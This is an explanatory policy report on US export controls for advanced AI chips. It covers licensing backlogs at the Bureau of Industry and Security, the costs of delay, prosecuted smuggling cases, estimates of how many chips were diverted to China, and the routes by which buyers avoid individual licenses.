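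BIS's budget rose 23% for fiscal year 2026, but most of the increase was for enforcement. BIS also planned to add 100 staff by July. The person familiar with its operations described many of those who left as disgruntled and unwilling to change how they worked. Even if that is right, someone else has to review the applications they would have handled, and new officers need time to learn what a plausible data center order looks like.

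### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

Suppose 100 applications arrive every working day and the staff can decide 95. After a year of 250 working days, 1,250 applications are waiting. At 95 a day,

1,250 ÷ 95 ≈ 13,

so a new application waits 13 working days before anyone opens it. After two years it waits 26. Replacing the missing staff stops the queue from growing but doesn't shorten it. To clear 1,250 applications within a year, the office would need enough people to decide 105 a day.

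Queues also form when the staff can keep up on average, because applications arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model, with a single reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review begins is

u ÷ (1 − u)

times the length of an average review, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps applicants waiting for the length of 4 reviews. At 95%, it is 19. An office with many reviewers does better than this, but its waits also rise steeply as it runs out of slack.

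According to figures in Transport Topics, applications fell by 15% in 2025, while the number BIS processed fell by about 25%, to 30,500. If BIS kept pace with applications in 2024, it processed about 40,700 that year and received about 34,600 in 2025. By this rough estimate, the queue grew by about 4,100 applications in 2025, or 49 days of work at that year's rate. Missing staff can't account for all of that growth, because the government also shut down for 43 days in late 2025, or 12% of the year.

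### Decisions that wait at the top

Some applications wait even after licensing officers have finished reviewing them. Several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications, mainly for China, at the final approval stage until its leadership decided on a policy. Some companies had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of their applications, an option that favors large companies.

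Bloomberg's sources inside and around the agency gave a similar account. They said that soon after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to stop all processing, and that the pause lasted for months. They also said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on reviewing and being able to veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word as well. When companies complained about delays, Kessler told them to call him.

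BIS handles 30,500 applications a year, more than one person can read. Spending five minutes on each would take about ten hours every working day. Kessler reportedly has software that lets him block individual licenses, so he presumably lets most pass and the delay falls on the ones he stops.

The administration disputes much of this. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause, and the person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked Kessler whether he was personally reviewing applications. The evidence that leaders held decisions is fairly good for China, because exporters and agency staff separately described the same thing, but it is weaker for other destinations.

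### Disagreement between departments

Reviewers at Defense, State and Energy don't always see what BIS knows about a buyer. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign companies are, but it keeps them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes don't know such a report exists.

Some reviewers have recommended denial just to force a dispute, because BIS shares more information once a case is disputed. This makes sense for a reviewer who wants that information, but the applicant then has to wait for a committee to settle an objection that nobody may really hold.

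License conditions cause disputes too. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the departments had agreed on them. BIS said it had done so in five cases, because the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or didn't apply to the sale. In 2023 it agreed to send such disagreements to the dispute process instead, which protects the other departments but takes longer.

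These disputes can only end if the committees meet, and Warren asked whether they were still meeting regularly. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips although cabinet officials and intelligence agencies had raised national security concerns.

### Announcements without rules

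Eighteen months passed between the announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and the rule that formally removed it. In that time, the Commerce Department drafted a replacement and withdrew it. Without a general standard, officials had to settle large sales one at a time. Licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required purchases to be matched dollar for dollar with investment in the United States, and Tom's Hardware points out that each such deal needs its own negotiation. Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for part of Trump's first term, praised this approach as more stringent than country-wide caps. It may well be, but it takes up senior officials' time.

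BIS also issued a rule in September 2025 that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. To comply, exporters had to find out who owned their customers, but that November BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

Companies also had fewer chances to ask BIS what it wanted. According to Zheng, BIS stopped most meetings of the technical committees through which companies advise it and postponed its annual conference. Almost half of the companies she surveyed complained of unclear policy. BIS reports that it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase could reflect better service or more confusion among exporters.

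Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists staff turnover and the shutdown, "among other factors", as causes of slower licensing. The number of days these factors added is unknown.

### Incomplete applications

BIS doesn't publish how many applications arrive incomplete, or how long applicants take to answer its questions. The companies in the CSIS survey probably made few basic mistakes, since 94% had full-time compliance staff and 77% had more than ten years' experience with BIS licensing. Incomplete paperwork probably explains more of the delay for small sellers, whom the survey hardly reached.

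The paperwork has also grown. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires certifications and test results, each of which an applicant can get wrong and an officer has to check.

### Real data centers that look like fronts

Suppose a company registered in Johor last year applies to receive 2,000 H200s. It has a lease, a power contract, a bank account and two unknown customers. It would file much the same documents whether it was a start-up about to open its first data center or a company that existed only to forward the servers to Shenzhen.

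Officials have reason to worry that exported chips will end up in China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia.

A visit would often show whether a buyer is legitimate, but visits before shipment are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 of them, about one for every 565 applications, took place before a license decision. Most reviewers have to judge the buyer from documents. An honest company without a track record has to wait because other companies have lied, and it can do little to speed up the review.

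### Is careful review the reason?

The administration's main reply is that it has stopped approving applications without proper scrutiny. Commerce declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a White House spokesman said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" were over. BIS similarly says in its annual report that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a drop of about 96% in the monthly rate.

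This is a real change in policy, but it concerns companies the government has already singled out. Most data center companies in Malaysia or Brazil aren't on the Entity List. Closer scrutiny can explain why BIS takes longer over a buyer it knows little about, but not why an application waits for months after the reviewers have finished, or why a company can't find out whether anyone has started on it. BIS can also refuse an application quickly, which at least lets the exporter sell the chips to someone else.

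### What the five new countries may add

BIS now receives license applications it didn't receive before, for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers limits the number of applications. Licenses that can cover several years of shipments also limit it, so the workload depends more on the number of buyers than on the number of chips.

According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, BIS expected its January 2025 rule on chip factories to bring in 375 more applications a year. If the five countries added 1,000, that would be only 3% of the 2025 total, and six more people could handle them at the 2023 rate of 174 per position. But if an application for a large AI data center takes five times as long as an average one, the same 1,000 would add 16% to the workload, nearly all of it for the few officers who understand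 advanced chips.

The remote access provision also creates a rush, because the existing data centers it covers must have a license, not just a pending application, by February 17, 2027. If BIS takes its average of 62 days, they have to apply by December 17, 2026. If it takes 76 days, they had to apply by December 3, two weeks after the rule came out.

### What a delay costs

Take an order of AI chips worth $100 million that arrives 76 days late. Assume that the chips lose 30% of their value a year as better ones come out, and that the money tied up in them costs 10% a year. The cost is then

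$100 million × (0.30 + 0.10) × 76 ÷ 365 ≈ $8.3 million,

or about $110,000 a day. Roughly $6.2 million of this is lost value and $2.1 million is the cost of capital. For the 2,000 H200s in the Malaysian example, at $30,000 each, the total would be about $5 million.

Both rates are assumptions. The table shows the cost in millions of dollars for the same $100 million order at other rates and waiting times.

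| Days of delay | 15% lost value, 5% capital | 30% lost value, 10% capital | 45% lost value, 15% capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (BIS average, 2023) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 62 (BIS average, 2025) | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 76 (chips for allies, early 2025) | 4.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 135 (CSIS median, mainly non-China sellers) | 7.4 | 14.8 | 22.2 |
| 210 (CSIS median, mainly China sellers) | 11.5 | 23.0 | 34.5 |

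Faster licensing would save only part of these sums. An order still waited 38 days in 2023, so returning to that pace would save about $4.2 million of the $8.3 million.

The assumption about lost value is the weaker one. When chips are scarce, old models can rise in price, as the H200 did in mainland China during 2026. If the chips hold their value, a 76-day delay costs only the $2.1 million in capital. But the calculation leaves out the rent and power contract for an empty building, and the customers who go elsewhere.

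How much harm a wait does also depends on whether the buyer can plan for it. If a license reliably took 76 days, the seller could apply 76 days before the servers were ready, and the wait would do almost no harm. In the CSIS survey, 85% of companies said they already allow for licensing delays when they plan sales. But they can't do this well when one application takes a month and the next a year, and several companies have stopped pursuing some business because they can't predict the wait.

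## How are chips diverted, and how much of it does licensing stop?

In the largest chip smuggling cases that US prosecutors have brought, the defendants allegedly bought chips through ordinary commercial channels, lied to the seller about who would use them, and sent them to China without ever having a license from BIS. Because the best-documented smugglers never went through license review, its value is hard to judge.

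### Where sellers lose control

Nvidia designs its chips, contract factories make them, and companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build them into servers. A server maker may sell directly to a data center company or through distributors and resellers. The data center company then uses the servers itself or rents them out.

Each seller deals mainly with the next buyer and relies on that buyer's word about everything further down the chain. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". That description is fair but convenient for Nvidia, which can see further than one sale when it looks, as it did when it counted the servers at one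 Singaporean customer's sites.

Sellers also have little financial reason to look for diversion. They get paid on delivery, and a front company that pays on time and keeps ordering is a good customer.

A seller may learn little about who is funding an order. In one case, according to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, a small Texas firm, on January 15, 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 H100 and H200 chips. The deposit was under 3% of the price and came from another company's money, but on paper a Texas company was buying hardware in the United States, and a domestic sale needs no export license.

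### The main cases

#### Super Micro

The largest case involves roughly $2.5 billion of servers. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, of conspiring to divert servers to China. The three allegedly got a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use, and many of them went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia, then to China.

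The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent in 2024 and 2025, not an amount that prosecutors have traced to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted within a few weeks in April and May 2025, and that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1 gave Super Micro's own compliance staff false documents and, when the staff came to audit the servers in August 2025, showed them thousands of non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department.

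Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

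#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, since chips can be in storage, in transit or lawfully resold.

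On December 8, 2026, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive. The three charges against him carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

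Prosecutors have charged three individuals, but not Megaspeed, and haven't accused Nvidia. Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on its internal do-not-ship list, reportedly because Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. That list binds only Nvidia, whereas BIS's Entity List binds every exporter.

#### Operation Gatekeeper

An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper caught Hao Global, and the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with almost no assets and said that more than $50 million of its money came from companies and people tied to China.

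Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 18, 2026, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes charges against two more businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who ran technology companies in Virginia and New York. Prosecutors say the two men separately conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company.

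Here too the headline figure, $160 million, is larger than the value of the chips known to have reached China. Hsu's plea deal supports a count of 1,776. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $53 million, a third of the headline figure.

#### Smaller cases

Prosecutors have also charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Another four people face charges in Florida over Nvidia chips for China (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Most known cases are small ones like these, which together account for very little of the known volume of diverted chips.

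### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as a little more than two.

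At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the range, they would provide more computing power than all the chips China had bought legally or made itself.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended them, giving more weight to the one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains.

#### Counting chips on the way out

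Epoch AI listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, so these two cases make up 89% of the total.

It then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed it allowed for the possibility that none did. Finally it scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. This last step matters most. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents are left after the reductions. The total is then

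130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which is close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. If only 10% comes to light, the total is 1.3 million. If 80% does, it is about 160,000.

Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 25% is based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its report gives the upper end of the range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a chip smuggler who sets up a new company for each deal may be more like a drug courier than a tax evader, because the earlier shipments would be harder to trace.

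#### Counting chips on sale in China

The other method starts from sellers in China, where trading in these chips isn't illegal. Reporters have found dozens of them. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. Taking the geometric middle of both ranges gives

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

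for that year. The full model lets all the inputs vary at once and arrives at a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two methods roughly agree, but they aren't independent. Several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and Super Micro's servers featured heavily in the press reports on the Chinese market. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

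Other estimates have the same problem. Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. But ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI also took much of its seller model from CNAS.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
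| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds. Computing power grew more because smugglers had switched to newer, faster chips.

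The December 2026 charges came after this estimate and could raise or lower it. They make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. But Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate, so if some of the same servers are in both, it counted them twice. The overlap may be small, since Megaspeed's known imports came from other suppliers and Shao allegedly ordered through his own companies.

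### What a license review can catch

Chips have reached Chinese users through three kinds of failure, and a license review is suited to only one of them.

**Some sales needed no license.** China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the export limits, before the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these imports equaled about 220,000 H100s in computing power, a third of its median estimate for all smuggled chips. Chinese companies could also freely rent chips abroad until November 2026. License reviewers can't stop transactions that nobody has to report, so closing these gaps takes a new rule.

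The year of confusion over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is a borderline case. By BIS's reading, any sales without a license were violations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors stricter controls, considers it a loophole that the government created. On either view, no application reached a reviewer. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) cites a surge in orders to Southeast Asia during that year. Much of that surge must have been for ordinary data center construction, so it is weak evidence of how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries.

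**Some buyers lie about who they are or what they want.** This is what license review is for, and the Super Micro case suggests that it could have helped. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. By Epoch AI's estimate it bought about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, these would draw

10,000 × 10 kW = 100 megawatts

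before cooling. A reviewer who asked for the power contract would have had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

In 2024 and 2025, a sale to a genuine data center company in most of Southeast Asia didn't need a license, so Company-1 only had to convince Super Micro's compliance staff, and Super Micro's own salespeople helped it do that. If Company-1 was in one of the five countries added in November 2026, the same order would now need a license, unless its parent company was American. But a license review would be less effective against a company like Megaspeed, which has real data centers with power and tens of thousands of chips in place. Hao Global was a Texas company, so the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers is also only as reliable as the check on who is behind them.

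**Some chips are diverted after a lawful sale.** A buyer may pass every check and later resell its servers, perhaps because it runs short of money or a broker offers twice what it paid. Or the chips may first change hands inside the United States, as Hao Global's did, and then leave the country without the original seller's knowledge. A license review happens too early to catch this. It can lead to conditions on resale and reporting, but someone then has to check that the buyer follows them, through inspections, records or technical verification of the chips' location.

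### Inspections

BIS carried out about seven checks each working day in fiscal year 2025, not counting the few made before a license decision. That figure covers the whole world and every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to chemicals. For years a single export control officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The larger enforcement budget for 2026 should allow more checks.

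More visits will help less if inspectors are easy to fool. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection of 2,107 servers. An inspector can count that many boxes in an afternoon, but opening them and confirming that the machines inside work takes much longer. The replicas in the Super Micro case could fool only an inspector who skipped that step. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, but inspectors working abroad usually have to give it.

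Inspections still have some use. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public. Lying to an inspector also gives prosecutors another charge, and such lying is part of what Sun has now admitted.

### Why a fine deters so little

The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR, allows a civil fine of up to a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Each criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors usually add charges of conspiracy to smuggle and conspiracy to defraud the United States, each of which carries up to five more years.

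Twice the value sounds like a lot. But whether it deters anyone depends on the profit, the chance of getting caught and how much of the fine the government can collect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and makes a profit of G. If the government catches the smuggler, it takes the profit and collects a fine of F. Smuggling breaks even when the chance of getting caught is

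G ÷ (G + F).

At any lower chance, it pays on average. The table leaves out the smuggler's other costs.

| Fine collected on $100 million of chips | Break-even chance, resale at 1.5 times cost | Break-even chance, resale at 2 times cost |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million (double the current maximum) | 11% | 20% |
| $200 million (current maximum) | 20% | 33% |
| $50 million | 50% | 67% |
| $10 million | 83% | 91% |

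If the chance of a fine is 25%, in line with Epoch AI's guess, the current maximum fine is enough to deter smuggling at the lower resale price but not at the higher one. Even 25% is a high estimate, because it is the share of smuggling that anyone notices, including journalists, and many of those cases never end in a fine.

Doubling the maximum fine would make smuggling lose money on average in both columns, provided that the smuggler could pay. A shell company with almost no assets can't, so a $400 million fine would be little worse for Hao Global than a $200 million one. A higher maximum would mainly affect Nvidia, the server makers and the large cloud companies, which have money to lose. That could still help by giving them a reason to check their customers more carefully. To deter the smugglers themselves, the government has to raise the chance of catching them, as proposals for location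 checks and whistleblower rewards aim to do.

Prison is a stronger threat than a fine, because people can't avoid a sentence by letting their company go bankrupt. But it works only on people the United States can arrest, and two of the four people charged over the Super Micro servers are still at large.

### Have the controls held China back anyway?

Export controls can make a large difference even when many chips are smuggled past them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of around 22 million H100-equivalents. If smuggled chips were a third of China's supply, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total, which is a small share for a country with several of the world's leading AI companies.

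Demand was much higher than the supply from smugglers. Companies asked BIS to let them sell 3.4 million chips to China, about five times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, though some requests may overlap. The markup on smuggled chips is further evidence. If a smuggled chip costs 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, the same budget buys only half to two-thirds as many.

FDD reaches the harsher conclusion that enforcement is failing. It cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military tried to buy Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began, for units that work on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, among other things. FDD also points out that the military still wanted Nvidia chips while it was using more and more of Huawei's, so Chinese chips were not yet a full substitute. Limiting the supply can therefore still hurt. But even 1% of the smuggled chips would be several thousand,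 enough for many military projects, so the controls may limit China's commercial AI companies much more than its military.

It is harder to say how much of the shortage is due to American controls. Epoch AI's figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the 9% understates their computing power. China's own limits on imports also contribute to the shortage.

American policy can also change China's supply of chips faster than smugglers can. If most of the chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were H200s, the agency licensed more computing power in six months than smugglers had probably delivered in two years. But few of the approved chips had reached the mainland by the autumn.

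## Which buyers can already avoid an individual license?

Buyers headquartered in the US are excluded from the license requirement. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier shipping 2,000 H200s to a Malaysian cloud company's building in Johor has needed a license, but a supplier shipping the same order to an American cloud company next door has only had to file reports. This exclusion is the only broad way to avoid individual review that is clearly in force for H200-class chips in countries where they require a license. The other routes cover different chips or chips still in production, have no known users, or never took effect.

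### American companies in five countries

The exclusion covers the five countries that the November 2026 rule added. The seller decides for itself that the buyer qualifies, ships the chips and reports the sale, so the buyer doesn't have to apply for anything or wait for anyone. Whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster. The reports are monthly, starting on December 1, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter.

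Even with the exclusion, the American company would need a license to put the same chips in Saudi Arabia, or to rent more than 757 of them in Johor to Chinese customers. A Chinese company's American subsidiary doesn't get the exclusion, because the parent test still applies to it.

Even so, the exclusion is worth a lot. On the assumptions used earlier for the cost of delay, a 62-day wait for 2,000 H200s costs the Malaysian company about $4 million, which its American neighbor avoids. Gayed praises the exclusion for favoring American companies over foreign competitors, in an article that also promotes Nvidia's shares. Another argument for the exclusion is security, since a large American cloud company has assets and executives within reach of US courts.

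That argument doesn't work for an American shell company like Hao Global. A monthly report might draw attention to such a firm if it suddenly received 2,400 chips in Malaysia, but by then the chips could be in China.

With no government reviewer, the seller has to check the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a list of warning signs that BIS published in May 2025. One is a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers. BIS also told sellers to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. At roughly 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 10 megawatts could run about 8,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling, so a site with only 2,000 chips would be well below that threshold.

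A seller that ships to a buyer who doesn't qualify has exported without a license and faces the usual penalties. Ignoring warning signs doesn't protect the seller. In July 2025 an exporter paid a $140 million penalty for violations that BIS based on "reason to know", the first case of its kind according to Morgan Lewis. Banks and landlords can also be liable, because General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from financing, storing, using or servicing an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

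### License exceptions

Five license exceptions, or standing permissions to ship, have mattered for AI chips.

| Exception | What it covers | Destinations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Weaker data center chips, and powerful chips not meant for data centers | Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China | Probably in force |
| Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | The same kinds of chips | Country Groups D:1 and D:4 | Probably in force |
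| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Chips sent for development, production or storage | All except arms-embargoed countries | In force |
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) | Advanced chips | 18 allies and partners | Removed |
| Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Limited amounts of computing power | All except arms-embargoed countries | Removed |

NAC dates from 2023 and was meant for consumer products that also perform well on AI, and for data center chips that fall short of paragraph 3A090.a, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, is a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 limit. For sales to China, the exporter notifies the government, which has 25 days to allow the sale or require a license, according to the National Law Review. By comparison, BIS takes an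 average of 62 days on a license.

In 2024 BIS split off the less risky destinations into a separate exception, ACA, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Both exceptions are older than the Diffusion Rule, and Gayed doesn't list them among those that BIS removed in November, so they are probably still in force. Neither covers H200s, which are powerful and made for data centers.

The ACM exception came from the Diffusion Rule, and BIS kept it. It covers shipments for developing, producing and storing chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It matters more now that shipments to Malaysia need a license, because many chips are packaged and tested there. BIS narrowed the exception soon after creating it, in its rule on chip factories, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence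 Measures*. ACM allows a factory in Penang to package chips, but it doesn't cover installing them in a data center.

Another exception, called RPL, covers servicing and replacing equipment. BIS clarified in 2024 that its limits for AI chips apply to companies from restricted countries wherever they are.

### Data centers approved in advance

A validated end user is a foreign company that the US government has vetted and put on a list. Its suppliers can ship it specified items without applying for a license each time. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) notes that the items differ by company, and that BIS removed three companies in China from the program in December 2024. A company that loses the status needs individual licenses again.

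The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers that October. An approved data center could receive nearly everything on the control list that it needed, except most military items, so it wouldn't have to wait for controlled networking equipment after its chips were approved.

In return, the operator had to accept much closer scrutiny than an ordinary applicant faced. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask for details of the operator's customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. Validated end users must let US officials inspect their sites and records.

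Under the general procedure for validated end users, a committee of the reviewing departments has 30 days to decide once it has a complete application. As with licenses, time spent waiting for answers doesn't count toward the 30 days. Approval takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it, while removal takes only a majority. The foreign government's assurance could take far longer than the committee's review.

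There is no public record of BIS approving any data center this way. In 2024 most of Southeast Asia didn't need a license, so companies there had no reason to apply. Companies in the Gulf did need one, but three months after the program began, BIS rewrote it in the Diffusion Rule, and four months later BIS said it wouldn't enforce the new version.

The program may also no longer exist. Gayed writes that BIS removed the data center provisions in November 2026, although the original program predates the Diffusion Rule. If he is right, the Malaysian company in the example can't apply to become a trusted buyer, even though it now has a reason to.

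### What the Diffusion Rule would have allowed

Under LPP, a company could have received roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, and those chips wouldn't have counted toward its country's quota under the Diffusion Rule.

A university, hospital or start-up rarely needs more than 1,700 such chips, which would cost about $51 million at $30,000 each. It could have ordered them without needing to know how long BIS would take to review a license application or whether its country had any quota left.

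The exception would have been just as attractive to smugglers, because the limit applied to each company and companies are cheap to set up. Thirty front companies could have ordered

30 × 1,700 = 51,000 chips

a year, as many as the basic quota for an entire country. Reselling one company's allowance at 1.5 times its cost would have brought in $25 million before expenses.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described this problem at the time. BIS seemed to rely on each buyer to report how much of its allowance it had used. A company that had used up its allowance could buy more chips through another company, and the exporter would usually have no way to detect the later transfer. The rule prohibited such transfers inside a country, but enforcing that prohibition still required someone to detect them.

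Large buyers could instead qualify under the rule as data center validated end users, either "universal" (from the United States and certain allies) or "national" (from most other countries). A universal validated end user could build data centers around the world under a single authorization, subject to limits on where it placed its computing power. A national one could get far more chips than the country quota would otherwise have left it.

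Approval also meant these companies didn't have to compete for quota. CSIS expected other buyers to apply for licenses before they had final contracts, to hold a place. But it warned that national status had considerable drawbacks, since a company might have to disclose trade secrets to the US government and reconsider its business with China.

BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody needed these routes, and there is no evidence of how many front companies would have tried to use them.

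### Agreements with Gulf governments

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) need licenses for advanced chips, and their governments negotiated directly for those licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in the two countries, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). That equals the computing power of at least 80,000 H200s.

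In return, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. The buyers also had to meet what the administration called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Morgan Lewis compares to the conditions the Diffusion Rule would have placed on large purchases.

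Buyers still need licenses under these agreements, but the agreements settle the political question first, which gives officials a reason to approve a very large application. The process was also slow, with approvals coming six months after President Trump announced AI partnerships with both countries in May 2025. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery either, as the H200s that BIS approved for China showed.

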